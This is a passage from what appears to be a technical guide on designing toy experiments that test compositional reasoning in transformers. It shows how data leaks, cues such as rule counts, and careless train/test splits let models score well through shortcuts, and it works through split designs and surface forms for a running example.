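*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) describes a large leak in its own data. The models were recurrent-depth transformers, which pass the input through the same block of layers several times. Each query gave a starting entity and a sequence of relations, and the model had to name the entity at the end of the chain without writing down the steps. Entities and relations correspond to the items and operations of the running example.

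The researchers trained models on chains of up to 40 steps, and several did well even on chains of 80. This looked like very deep composition and seemed to imply that the models were resolving several steps in a single layer, so the researchers looked more closely.

The researchers took a 60-step query that a model had processed and a random query of the same length. Using activation patching, they swapped in the random query's activations one at a time, at every input position and every layer of every pass, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. The large effects were concentrated at the last few relations. Patching the rest of the chain changed the preference much less, which shouldn't happen if the model were following all 60 steps. The model had learned to map a short ending of the sequence directly to the answer.

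This explains why the longer test didn't expose the problem. Its 80-step queries are twice as long as any in training, but they are no harder than 10-step queries for a model that reads only the last few relations.

Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with 200 entities and 10 relations, and made each relation a random permutation of the entities. Every entity therefore had exactly one outgoing link for each relation, giving 2,000 atomic facts. They then generated 15,000 chains of each length from 2 to 40. The models still generalised to longer chains than they had trained on, but by a much smaller margin (in one case from 16 steps to 24).

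### Why a few relations can be enough

The arithmetic of this leak is simple enough to do in advance. Suppose there are N entities and R relations, but each entity has outgoing links for only d of the relations. An entity then has a d/R chance of having a link for any given relation. To follow a sequence of m relations, it needs the first link, the entity it reaches needs the second, and so on. So the number of entities from which a given sequence can be followed is about

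N × (d/R)^m

Kohli and colleagues used a graph for a separate two-step experiment that makes a good illustration, though it isn't the one on which the 80-step result appeared. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and each entity has 20 outgoing links on average, so d/R is about 0.1. If the links are otherwise random, a guesser that never sees the starting entity could do this well:

| Final relations known | Entities that fit a random sequence | Best possible score, roughly |
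|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 91% |

The 0.2 in the last row means that most sequences of four relations can't be followed from any entity. But the experimenter built each query from a real path, so its sequence can be followed from at least one entity, and about four times in five there is no other. The four relations then determine where the chain is four steps before the end, and therefore the answer. Even with two relations, the guesser scores 5%, which is a hundred times the chance level of 1 in 2,000 but far too low to be mistaken for mastery.

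When every relation is a permutation of all the entities, d equals R, and the number of entities that fit stays at N no matter how many relations the guesser is given. This is why the rebuilt dataset no longer has the leak, and why the running example also uses permutations.

Rebuilding the dataset does not bring every baseline down to chance. A model that follows a chain correctly until the last step, then ignores the last relation, has only ten possible answers. Allowing for coincidences, it can be right about 12% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. The number of relations sets this baseline, so adding entities can't push it below 10%.

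### Paths that merge

The answer can also leak when paths merge. Suppose every entity has a link for every relation, but each link goes to an entity chosen at random. Two entities can then link to the same entity. Once two paths have met, they stay together as long as they follow the same relations, so over a long chain, many starting points end at the same entity.

The size of the leak is easy to estimate if we treat every step as a fresh random map. Two different paths avoid each other at a given step with probability 1 − 1/N. If we pick two starting entities at random, possibly the same one twice, the probability that they end in the same place after k steps is

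1 − (1 − 1/N)^(k+1)

With 200 entities and 60 steps, the probability that two starting points share an ending is 26%. If the possible endings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this probability is p₁² + p₂² + …, which can't be larger than the largest of them. Guessing the most likely ending from the relations alone, without the starting entity, therefore scores at least 26%, more than 50 times the chance level. At 80 steps, the minimum rises to 33%.

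By 60 steps, the 200 starting points have merged into about seven endings on average. These figures are approximate because a real dataset would reuse a small set of relations, but experimenters can count the endings for their own maps. Permutations avoid the problem because they never merge two paths.

This leak makes the right answer easier to guess as the chain gets longer, even though a right answer on a longer chain looks more impressive.

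### Cues that come from the problem itself

Both of these leaks came from how the experimenter built the graph. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that some cues come from the problem itself, and that removing them all is impractical. Its evidence comes from SimpleLogic, the collection of logic problems mentioned in the previous section.

Each problem has facts such as "Alice is smart", rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and a query such as "Alice is sad". The model has to predict whether the query follows from the facts and rules. A problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and takes at most six steps of reasoning. A network with BERT's architecture can solve every problem in the collection when its weights are set by hand, so a failure can't be due to a lack of capacity.

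They generated problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The "answers first" method decides which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that are consistent with this. Either method can produce any problem in the collection. (They avoided drawing evenly from all possible problems because more than 99.99% of those have 30 adjectives and 120 rules.) They trained BERT on data from each method, with 560,000 problems per dataset divided between training, validation and testing:

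| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on a mixture gave at least 95.6% accuracy at every depth. But accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the answers-first method to allow more alternative proofs.

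One cue is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more true answers. In the rules-first data, 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. A guesser can use this cue without reading the rules. More facts also make a true answer more likely. Rules with more conditions are harder to apply, so a higher average number of conditions makes a true answer less likely.

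Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the first cue by discarding problems until true and false were equally common for each number of rules. Of 2,322 problems with 80 rules, they could keep only 339. If a fraction q of the problems have the rarer answer, the experimenter can keep only a fraction 2q and must generate 1/(2q) times as many. Balancing problems with up to 80 rules took ten times the usual amount of data, or 5.6 million problems. They estimated that going up to 110 rules would take more than a hundred times the usual amount.

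Training on the balanced data did help, raising accuracy on six-step answers-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The model trained on the original data also did worse on balanced six-step problems (88.3%) than on ordinary ones (95.5%). The researchers conclude that this model had been counting rules. This seems likely, although balancing would also have weakened any other cue correlated with the number of rules.

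Removing several cues together is much harder. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, so balancing them would take at least 5.5 times as much data. If the average number of conditions was also between 2.65 and 2.75, then 97.5% were true and the factor was 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, 99.1% were true and the factor was 55.6. Some other combinations of values would be worse. There are also cues that nobody has thought of, which can't be balanced at all.

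The argument is strongest for tasks like this one, where the size of a problem affects its answer. The running example is better protected, because all composed queries have the same length and the permutations make every item equally common as an answer. But even there, trying to lower the 22% baseline made a new form of elimination possible.

### Later work on the same problems

*Reasoning in Transformers*, a later paper, tests whether writing out the proof makes a model reason despite the cues. It uses BART, a model of similar size to BERT that can generate text. A version trained on rules-first problems, which wrote the whole proof before answering, scored 84.5% on new rules-first problems and 75.2% on answers-first ones. The researchers think it was still using the number of rules as a cue.

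They then had BART pick only the next rule to apply, while an ordinary program applied it and returned the updated problem. Accuracy was above 99.8% whichever data they used for training and testing. This improvement doesn't show that a transformer can follow the chain internally, because here the program keeps track of it.

Much larger models can solve the problems. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* by Roy, M and colleagues (2025), GPT-5 got 100% on problems of up to 11 steps, whether they used ordinary adjectives or random strings instead. Claude Opus 4.1 got 93% with adjectives but only about 65% with random strings. Small models that Roy and colleagues trained further on the task got 71–76% with adjectives and 53–61% with random strings. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 are both reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, so their scores are weak evidence of whether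 a small transformer can answer directly by following the rules.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, returned to small transformers trained from scratch. They still discarded problems to make true and false answers equally common at each depth. To weaken cues such as the number of rules, they also altered each problem just enough to reverse its answer, for example by removing a rule that the proof needed and adding a useless one with the same conclusion. In the rules-first data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019. The number of rules that concluded with the query remained more strongly correlated with the answer, at 0.131, down from 0.486.

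Vompa and Tammet also found a cue that remained after previous work had balanced the depth of unprovable problems by searching backwards from the query. When they measured depth forwards from the facts, most of the unprovable problems were still shallow, so a model could use depth to guess the answer. They balanced the forward depth instead.

In models that were also learning to write out the steps, the altered problems raised accuracy on answers-first problems of up to six steps by about seven percentage points. Other models showed no clear gain, perhaps because removing the easy cues left them with too little to learn from. Even with the altered problems and the other improvements, a typical eight-layer model got 95% on six-step rules-first problems but 62% on answers-first ones. A 128-layer model was about as accurate on answers-first problems when it answered directly as when it wrote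 out its reasoning, up to the six steps covered in training.

So a model may learn to generalise even if some cues remain. But low correlations don't prove that the cues are gone. Vompa and Tammet point out that the altered problems have correlations in the opposite direction, which cancel the original ones only on average. A model that learned to tell altered problems from original ones could still use the number of rules within each group.

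## Choosing test items on which the rule and the shortcut disagree

A test item can distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut only if the two give different answers to it. If both give H for "C f3 f7", a model that answers H could be using either, and more items like it wouldn't help. So for each shortcut on the list, the experimenter needs items that the shortcut gets wrong.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) trained several types of network to turn English statements into questions, such as "The bird will fly" into "Will the bird fly?" Two rules fitted all the training questions: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. They disagree on "The bird that can sing will fly". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the bird that can sing fly?", while moving the first one gives "Can the bird that sing will fly?"

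No training question came from a sentence on which the rules disagree. Every type of network averaged at least 95% on ordinary test sentences, but none succeeded on sentences where the rules disagree. On those, the transformers overwhelmingly moved the first auxiliary. These wrong answers were more informative than the low score because they matched a particular rule.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) reports that when such sentences, which fit only the main-auxiliary rule, went into the training data instead, a transformer generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps. This is a good way to teach the rule, but the experimenter can no longer find out which rule the model would have picked from the ambiguous data.

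In a toy task, experimenters usually make the rule and the shortcut disagree by holding items out of training. They can hold out single queries, whole pairs of operations, atomic facts that never appear inside a composed query, longer chains, or particular ways of writing a query (covered in the next section). Each choice rules out different shortcuts.

### Single queries and whole pairs

Elimination, the shortcut from the first section, also works when a pair's table has more than one gap. Suppose the experimenter holds out 4 of the 20 starting items for each pair of operations, which makes 400 test queries. A model that uses elimination can then guess among the four missing answers and score 25%, five times chance.

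Holding out 20 of the 100 pairs entirely also gives 400 test queries and 1,600 training queries, but this guesser then has nothing to eliminate, so its score drops to 5%.

The leak is easy to compute for any split. If a pair has m missing queries, the guesser gets each one right with probability 1/m, so it averages one right answer per pair whatever m is. Its expected score is therefore

(number of pairs with at least one missing query) / (number of test queries)

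The guesser also scores about 25% on an ordinary random split that holds out 20% of the queries. It scores about 64% when a random 5% are held out, so a smaller test set leaks more. Using more items lowers the guesser's score. With 200 items and 20% of each table missing, it has 40 candidates and scores 2.5%, which is still five times chance.

The permutations that fixed the leaks in the previous section also make elimination possible. Random maps would bring back the leak from merging paths, and by the earlier formula, a guesser given only the two operations would then score at least 14%. It is better to keep the permutations and hold out whole pairs.

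It isn't clear that networks learn elimination. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, simpler than transformers, to fill in grids where each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and column. On random 97 × 97 grids, the networks learned the training cells but got less than 0.14% of the others right, when chance is about 1%. Elimination would have put them above chance. They had probably reused symbols from the same row or column, which is always wrong in such a grid. The same kind of network generalised almost perfectly when the grid was an addition table with scrambled names. Still, holding out whole pairs takes no extra work, so there is little reason to risk a network using elimination.

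### Mirror images

When order doesn't matter, a held-out item may have a reordered copy in the training data. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) studied this with addition modulo 97 in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. In the standard experiment, a small transformer trains on a random half of the 9,409 sums and becomes accurate on the other half long after memorising the first. For about half of the test sums, the training data contains the same sum with the numbers swapped, such as 12 + 30 for 30 + 12.

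Tian and colleagues' only change was to keep every sum in the same half as its mirror image. The model's accuracy on the test half then stayed low in ten runs with different seeds and splits. When they kept only about 70% of mirror pairs together, the late improvement gradually came back.

This doesn't prove that the original model was looking up mirror images, which alone would get only about half of the test sums right. Tian and colleagues' explanation is that a training half full of mirror pairs carries less information, since each pair in effect contains the same fact twice. Under either explanation, success on the random split depended on a relation between training and test items that the experimenter might not have noticed.

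In the experiment on initial weights from the first section, Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a mirror image. Each input is nine tokens long and contains a number from 20 to 99, then two operation tokens, with irrelevant numbers in the remaining places. The four operations are "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" and "subtract 8", which make 16 ordered pairs. In training, they gave "subtract 2, subtract 8" a wrong answer, held out the reverse order, and gave the other fourteen pairs correct answers.

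On the missing pair, every model was scored against both the rule-based answer, x − 10, and the "symmetric" answer, x − 6, which comes from ignoring the pair's order. Any other answer suggests the model has learned neither the rule nor the shortcut.

The experiments varied the size of the starting weights through a number γ. The weights going into a layer with d inputs had a standard deviation of 1/d^γ, so a larger γ means smaller weights. With 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and γ = 0.8 gives about 0.008. Two-layer models reached the symmetric solution at γ = 0.5 and the rule-based one at γ = 0.8. Deep models with still larger starting weights often failed to reach 90% accuracy on new inputs, even for the pairs in training. The same trend appeared in GPT-2.

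Their explanation is that a model with small weights starts out simple and becomes only as complex as the data require. The rule needs four operations plus the one exception. A model that ignores the order needs ten tables, one for each unordered pair, and a model that memorises needs an entry for every input.

For each seed, Zhang and colleagues trained with nine learning rates and kept the best score for each of the two answers, then averaged over three seeds. Their results therefore show which solutions training can reach at a given weight size, but a typical run may be less clear-cut. The wrong answer also affects what the model learns. It made training unstable at high learning rates for models with small weights. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by leaving out both orders.

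Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made this their main design in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. All the training answers are correct, and the training data omits the pair "subtract 2" and "subtract 8" in both orders. No other pair adds up to −10, so a model can't pass the test by recognising a total it saw in training.

The GPT-2 experiments varied the starting weights together with weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training. With large starting weights and little weight decay, GPT-2 did badly on new inputs even for trained pairs. With intermediate settings, it handled trained pairs but not pairs left out of training, and with small starting weights and strong decay it handled both. A related paper, *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025), also left out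 both orders of a pair and found that the preference for the rule grew stronger as the starting weights got smaller.

The 2025 experiments tested for symmetric solutions without a wrong label by swapping the two missing operations and checking whether the model's answer stayed the same, right or wrong. In the middle of the range, models with smaller starting weights usually gave the same answer in both orders, while those with larger ones often didn't. Because sums don't depend on order, a model that follows the rule also gives the same answer in both orders, so the check is useful only for models that get the missing pairs wrong.

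The running example needs no wrong label either, because the order of its operations matters. The experimenter can leave "f7 f3" in training and hold out "f3 f7". A model that ignores the order will then apply f7 before f3, which is right for only about 1 item in 20.

A similar idea works when a model might copy from similar training items. In a test of ordinary addition with numbers up to 999, the same researchers held out every sum in which both numbers were between 400 and 600. With a random split, the model would have seen sums very close to each test sum. With this block held out, models with small starting weights or strong weight decay generally still learned to add, while the others did not generalise perfectly.

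### Sequences that only look new

Holding out a pair achieves little if another pair in training does the same thing. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences of operations composition-equivalent if they give the same output for every input under consideration. If the running example had an extra operation, f0, that leaves every item unchanged, then "f0 f3" and "f3 f0" would have identical tables. A model that had trained on one and treated the other as a synonym would score 100% on the held-out pair.

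The researchers measured the effect with six string operations, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or returning the most common letter. Many sequences of these operations give the same result, at least on some strings. The researchers grouped the equivalent sequences and varied the percentage of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. As this percentage rose from 0 to 100%, the accuracy of models that answered directly rose from almost zero to roughly 80%. Models still failed on some test sequences that had an equivalent in training, especially when the group was small.

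The result depends on how strictly the experimenter defines equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues normally linked two sequences if they agreed on at least 1% of strings. With that threshold, accuracy was 4% on a test set that shared no groups with training. When they required 95% agreement, accuracy was 84%, because many sequences that agreed on most strings now counted as different and could be split between training and test.

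A 1% threshold wouldn't work for the running example. Two unrelated permutations of 20 items agree on one item on average, so nearly all the pairs would end up in one group. Requiring agreement on at least half of the items would be better, because random permutations almost never agree on that many.

Random lookup tables have no such equivalences unless the experimenter adds them. Padding the sequences with a do-nothing operation was enough to raise direct models' accuracy on "unseen" sequences from zero to nearly perfect. Six lookup tables and one do-nothing step can be ordered in 5,040 ways but give only 720 distinct functions, because the do-nothing step can go in any of seven places without changing the result. The models had to be trained on four or five of a function's seven orderings before they could handle the others.

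Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a composition should count as unseen only if its overall function is new. This is a sensible standard for showing that a model combines operations. They found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, to predict the output of computer programs. Extra training improved its accuracy substantially if it included other programs for the same function, but only minimally otherwise.

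Models can behave differently on small numerical tasks than on lookup tables. In the 2025 experiments, some models got the subtraction pairs right even though those pairs had no equivalent in training. These models had arranged their number embeddings in a regular pattern that reflected the sizes of the steps. Random permutations have no such pattern, so success with sums is weak evidence about the running example.

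### Which pairs to hold out

The choice of held-out pairs also affects how well the model learns to apply each operation in each position. Suppose the experimenter holds out all 20 pairs that begin with f1 or f2. Elimination scores 5%, as it should, but the training data contains no composed queries with f1 or f2 as the first step. The model might fail only because it hasn't learned to apply them there.

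Pruthi and colleagues call the match between training and test in this respect module coverage. Their position-wise measure compares how often each operation occurs at each position:

shift = average over positions of Σ_i P_test(i) × ln(P_test(i) / P_train(i))

Here P_test(i) is the share of test sequences with operation i at that position, and P_train(i) is the same share for training sequences. The shift is zero if the shares match, and infinite if a test sequence has an operation at a position where it never appeared in training, as in the split with f1 and f2.

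In a milder case, the experimenter holds out five pairs beginning with each of f1 to f4 and balances the second operations. Each of those four operations then comes first in 1/4 of the test pairs but in only 5/80, or 1/16, of the training pairs. The first position contributes ln 4, or about 1.39, and the second contributes nothing, so the average is 0.69.

The models' accuracy fell steadily as this shift increased, even for models that wrote out every intermediate result. It fell faster on the string operations, probably because equivalences encouraged shortcuts. A second measure compares how often neighbouring pairs of operations occur. This measure is always infinite when a two-step test holds out whole pairs, so it can't help choose between such splits.

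In the running example, a simple choice is to hold out every pair whose second operation comes three or four places after the first, with f1 following f10. The held-out pairs include "f3 f6", "f3 f7", "f9 f2" and "f9 f3". Each operation is the first step in two held-out pairs and the second step in two others, so the position-wise shift is zero. The reverse of every held-out pair stays in training.

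An experimenter may also want to know whether a model can move an operation to a new position. Ramesh and colleagues treat this as a separate ability, distinguishing in-order compositions, which use each function only in its usual slot, from out-of-order ones. With N functions in each of L slots, there are N^L in-order compositions, and allowing functions to move raises the number to around (N × L)^L. Models could learn to handle both kinds, but they succeeded on out-of-order compositions only when the training compositions had some variety. Experimenters should test this ability separately from new pairs, so that they don't mistake one failure for the other.

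### Swapping one beginning for another

Even with whole pairs missing, a model can succeed without using any atomic facts. In the running example, f3 sends C to M. Suppose f5 sends D to M. Then "C f3" and "D f5" lead to the same answer whatever operation comes next. A model could learn this from the composed queries in training, and answer the missing query "C f3 f7" by copying the answer to "D f5 f7".

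Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) study this kind of generalisation in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They call two fragments of input functionally k-equivalent if the fragments share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer in every context they share. The k-coverage of a training set is every input a learner can reach from the training items by swapping equivalent fragments one at a time.

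With the split just described, "C f3" and "D f5" share six second operations in training (f1, f2, f3, f4, f5 and f10), so they are functionally 6-equivalent. Since "D f5 f7" is also in training, "C f3 f7" lies within the 6-coverage. All 400 test queries do, so a perfect swapper would score 100%. For each query, eight other beginnings lead to the same bridge value and occur in training with the required second operation, and each of the eight shares at least six other second operations with the query's own beginning.

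Whether this is a shortcut is debatable. A model that groups all the beginnings that lead to M has in effect computed the bridge value, even if nothing connects the group to the token M. Chang and colleagues found such groups inside their models, and changing the relevant activations changed the answers. This may be enough to show that a model can combine two steps, but it doesn't show that the model can combine facts it has learned separately, because swapping works only for beginnings that the model has already seen in composed queries.

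To isolate swapping, Chang and colleagues trained transformers on two-step queries but not on atomic facts. Each step used its own random table, with 50 possible tokens. Only 70% of each table's entries appeared in training. Accuracy on test queries that needed any other entry stayed at chance, about 2%, however long training went on.

On test queries inside the coverage, success depended on the amount of evidence. With 5,000 training queries, a learner that trusted a single shared context could have reached every ordinary test query, but the models needed about 20,000 to generalise fully within the researchers' time limit. In a run with 10,000, accuracy improved much sooner on queries with many shared contexts than on those with few. A random split mixes these easy and hard queries, so its average score depends partly on how much evidence each query has.

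The paper also works out how much data a swapper needs. With n tokens and a requirement of k shared contexts, the number of training queries for full coverage grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. Chang and colleagues also prove that some tasks need this much data when k is at least 2. They measured an exponent of 2.26 in their experiments, so doubling the number of tokens required nearly five times as much data. The exponent was similar for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Making a toy task bigger without adding enough training queries may therefore turn a success into a failure, even though the rule hasn't changed.

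Swapping fails when a token affects the answer in two ways, which the paper calls path ambiguity. If the effect of f7 also depended on the operation before it, "C f3" and "D f5" would both still give M, but they would no longer be interchangeable. In a task like this, models failed to generalise fully even after training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. One model reached 96% after extremely long training, but its activations still grouped inputs by bridge value and middle token together, with no single representation of the bridge value. Having the models write out the bridge value helped but didn't solve the problem.

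Coverage is an upper limit on what swapping can achieve, and a model may fall well short of it. For example, the model failed Ramesh and colleagues' test with two lookup tables even though most beginnings must have shared around 15 second tables. Token order may be part of the reason. Ramesh and colleagues put all the operations before the string, whereas in Chang and colleagues' queries, as in the running example, the second operation comes last, so the model can combine the first two tokens before reading it.

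Chang and colleagues list two other ways to generalise, both of which their random tables exclude. A model can use a general property of an operation, such as commutativity. Elimination is an example of this, since it relies on every operation being a permutation. A model can also learn an operation once and reuse it at another step. The running example permits all of these, so a high score on the 20 held-out pairs would not show which one the model had used.

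### Facts that never appear in a composed query

To rule out swapping, the experimenter can teach some atomic facts only in isolation, never as part of a composed query. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) uses this kind of split, with 95% of the facts available for composition and 5% isolated. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) further divides the test queries by whether the first fact, the second or both are isolated. Transformers usually learn to answer new combinations of the composed facts but fail on queries that use isolated ones, for reasons discussed in a later section. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports some success when the training format also puts the isolated facts where the second step would use them.

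In the running example, isolating 5% of the facts means isolating 10 of the 200, one for each operation. If "C f3" is one of them, it is the first step of ten composed queries and the second step of ten others, and all twenty must be excluded from the training set. Across the ten isolated facts, this removes about 195 queries, of which about 95 use an isolated fact only as the first step, 95 only as the second, and 5 as both.

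Elimination does surprisingly well on this test, even though the test looks much harder. The 195 queries are spread over all 100 pairs, so each pair's table has only one or two gaps. By the formula above, the guesser scores 100/195, or about 51%. A model that scored 50% might therefore seem to be using isolated facts in composition when it was only filling gaps. The experimenter can prevent this by also holding out the 20 whole pairs and testing only on the queries in those pairs that need an isolated fact. On these queries, of which there are about 39, elimination on the pair's table again scores only 5%.

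A sophisticated learner could still answer correctly by combining the two tricks. It could group the beginnings by swapping, then use the fact that f3 sends 19 items to 19 different groups to match C with the only group left. Isolating four facts for each operation instead of one would cut this learner's score to about 25% and provide more test queries. But its method is at least as complicated as the intended rule, so most experimenters could reasonably ignore this possibility.

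### Longer chains

The last option is to train on two-step queries and test on three-step ones, such as "C f3 f7 f2". The running example has 20,000 of these. Neither a table of two-step answers nor a list of training queries contains their solutions.

A good score on longer queries would be impressive if they are really harder. The 80-step chains in the previous section were not harder, because a short ending gave away the answer. A bad score is difficult to interpret, because a three-step query also puts operations at a position the model has never seen. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, direct models got nothing right when the number of random lookup tables changed. Even models that wrote out each step did well only at lengths close to those in training, and the researchers attribute most of this to changes in which operations appeared at which positions. So it is worth testing new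 pairs at the trained length as well.

The table gives the expected scores of two shortcuts at each level of the running example. A memorised list with random guesses scores about 5% at every level.

| Held out of training | Test queries | Elimination within a pair | Swapping beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query from each pair | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Four queries from each pair | 400 | 25% | 100% |
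| 20 whole pairs | 400 | 5% | 100% |
| All queries that use one of 10 isolated facts | about 195 | about 51% | about 5% |
| 20 whole pairs and all queries with isolated facts, tested where the two overlap | about 39 | 5% | about 5% |
| All three-step queries | 20,000 | 5% | about 5% |

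## Giving each concept several surface forms

The tests in the previous section always use the same token for an operation, so a model that has only linked the token f7 to certain answers can appear to have learned what the operation does. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by giving each concept several tokens, called its surface forms, and leaving some of them out of part of the training data.

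In the flawed version of the running example, a guesser that always answers H after f7 scores 52.5%. Suppose f7 has a second token, u7, that appears in the training data only in atomic facts. Each item is the answer to exactly one of the 20 facts of the form "x u7", so all answers are equally common after u7 in training, and the guesser's score drops to 5% on composed queries that end in u7. A model that follows the intended rule and has learned that u7 means the same as f7 does equally well with either token.

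The test would miss a model that learned the tokens were synonyms and answered H for both. Changing the forms exposes a link between a token and an answer, but not between a concept and an answer, so the data still need to be balanced.

Experimenters change surface forms by renaming every token once, giving each concept several tokens, or reassigning the tokens' meanings in every sequence.

### Renaming every token once

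Replacing all the words in a task with nonsense words does nothing to force a model trained from scratch to reason, because its embeddings start out random and no token has a meaning before training. If the experimenter swaps C and M throughout the data and also swaps their starting embeddings, training goes exactly as before, except that the two labels are exchanged. Since every token's starting embedding comes from the same distribution, renaming the tokens has the same effect as changing the seed.

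In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on move sequences from the board game Othello and from "Iago", the same game with the tokens for the squares scrambled. The Othello model scored 0.995 and the Iago model 0.994, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

Renaming is informative when the model already knows the words, as in Roy and colleagues' tests with random strings. It can also help in comparisons between models and people. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained models on stories whose content words had been replaced with made-up ones, then measured how well the models' activations predicted the brain activity of people reading English sentences. The score was 0.115 with made-up words and 0.107 with the originals, so the match did not seem to depend on familiar words.

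### Five forms in the running example

Suppose each item and each operation has five forms, marked a to e. C can appear as Ca, Cb, Cc, Cd or Ce, and f3 as f3a to f3e. The letters are only for the reader, as the model's input uses 150 unrelated tokens for these forms. Each composed query has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 written versions, for a total of 250,000 strings, and each atomic fact has 25, for a total of 5,000.

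It is tempting to put a random 80% of the composed strings in the training set and test on the other 20%. This gives about 50,000 test strings that the model has never seen, but practically no new queries. The probability that all the other 124 versions of a test query are also in the test set is

0.2^124 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷

On average, about 99 other versions of each test string are in training. A model can score 100% by learning which tokens are synonyms and memorising 2,000 answers, so this split tests knowledge of synonyms rather than composition. The leak occurs even with two forms per token. That gives 16,000 strings, and the expected number of test strings with no other version in training is 0.04.

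The experimenter should therefore split by query first and by form second. With the 20 held-out pairs from the previous section, 400 queries go into the test set in all their versions, which leaves 1,600 for training. The experimenter then chooses one form of every item and operation, say form e, and keeps it out of the composed training queries. Each of those queries has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions left, for a total of 102,400 training strings. The remaining composed strings make up three test sets, on which some simple strategies would score as follows:

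| Test strings | Number | Memorising strings | Memorising queries and knowing synonyms | Swapping equivalent parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained queries with at least one withheld form | 97,600 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Held-out pairs in familiar forms | 25,600 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Held-out pairs with at least one withheld form | 24,400 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

A high score on trained queries with withheld forms shows that the model treats different tokens as the same concept. The model could get this score without chaining two facts, because training included the answer to every one of those queries. The held-out pairs test whether it can chain them, and would do so even if each concept had only one form.

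The last column covers the swapping strategy that Chang and colleagues studied. Extra forms don't protect against this strategy. Ca and Ce give the same answers in all 50 atomic strings they share (ten operations with five forms each), so a model that swaps equivalent parts can treat them as interchangeable.

To rule out swapping, the experimenter still needs isolated facts, each isolated in all 25 versions. If only "Ca f3a" is missing from the composed queries, the model can still learn what C and f3 lead to from "Cb f3a" and the other versions, which is the same leak as in the random split.

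High training accuracy is no evidence that the model has grouped the forms, because a model with two million parameters, the size that Ramesh and colleagues used, could plausibly memorise every version separately. Storing one of 20 possible answers takes about 4.3 bits, so storing the answers to 102,400 strings takes roughly 440,000 bits, which is less than a quarter of a bit per parameter.

### Anchoring the withheld forms

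A withheld form still has to appear somewhere in training. If f3e never appeared, the model could not learn that it stands for f3 rather than f8. The query "Ca f3e f7a" would be equivalent to one with the first operation hidden, and the best possible score on such queries is about 22%, however well the model composes. If Ce never appeared, the best possible score on queries starting with it would be 5%.

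Atomic facts can provide this link. In the design above, f3e appears in 100 atomic strings, with every item in every form, and always has the same answers as f3a. In principle, two facts are usually enough to identify an operation, because there is about a 98% chance that none of the other nine operations agrees with it on both. But Chang and colleagues' models needed much more evidence than an ideal learner before they treated fragments as equivalent, so using all the facts is safer.

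Even then, the withheld forms are rare. In one pass through the data, f3a occurs 100 times in atomic strings and 5,120 times in composed ones, so it is 52 times as common as f3e. Repeating every atomic string 20 times lowers this ratio to below 4.

It also helps to break down the scores by position. The operation in an atomic fact is always the second token, so f7e never appears in third place during training. If the model fails only when the third token is a withheld form, it may not have learned to use that token there. Of the 61 versions of a query that contain a withheld form, 48 have just one (16 for each position), 12 have two, and one has three.

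A milder design avoids the position problem by withholding combinations of forms. For each trained pair of operations, the experimenter leaves out one form of the second operation, choosing different forms for different pairs. For example, "f1 f7" might never appear with f7e, and "f2 f7" never with f7b. Each form of f7 is still the second step in six or seven of the eight trained pairs that end in f7. This leaves 40,000 strings for testing whether the model recognises a familiar form in a new combination.

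Many transformers use the same weights to read a token and to produce it. If M is both an input and an answer, the activation that would produce M as the answer to "C f3" may already resemble the embedding of M as an input to f7. This resemblance makes the two steps easier to connect. Giving the answers their own 20 tokens removes this help and keeps chance accuracy at 5%.

With separate answer tokens, though, the model has to learn which answer token means the same as Ma to Me. It can learn this from composed queries, because "C f3" and M lead to the same answer whatever operation comes next. It cannot learn it from atomic facts alone, because they would look the same if the answer tokens stood for the items in a different order. An experimenter who trains only on atomic facts has to supply the link another way, such as identity training, which a later section covers.

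### Tokens that never appear in training

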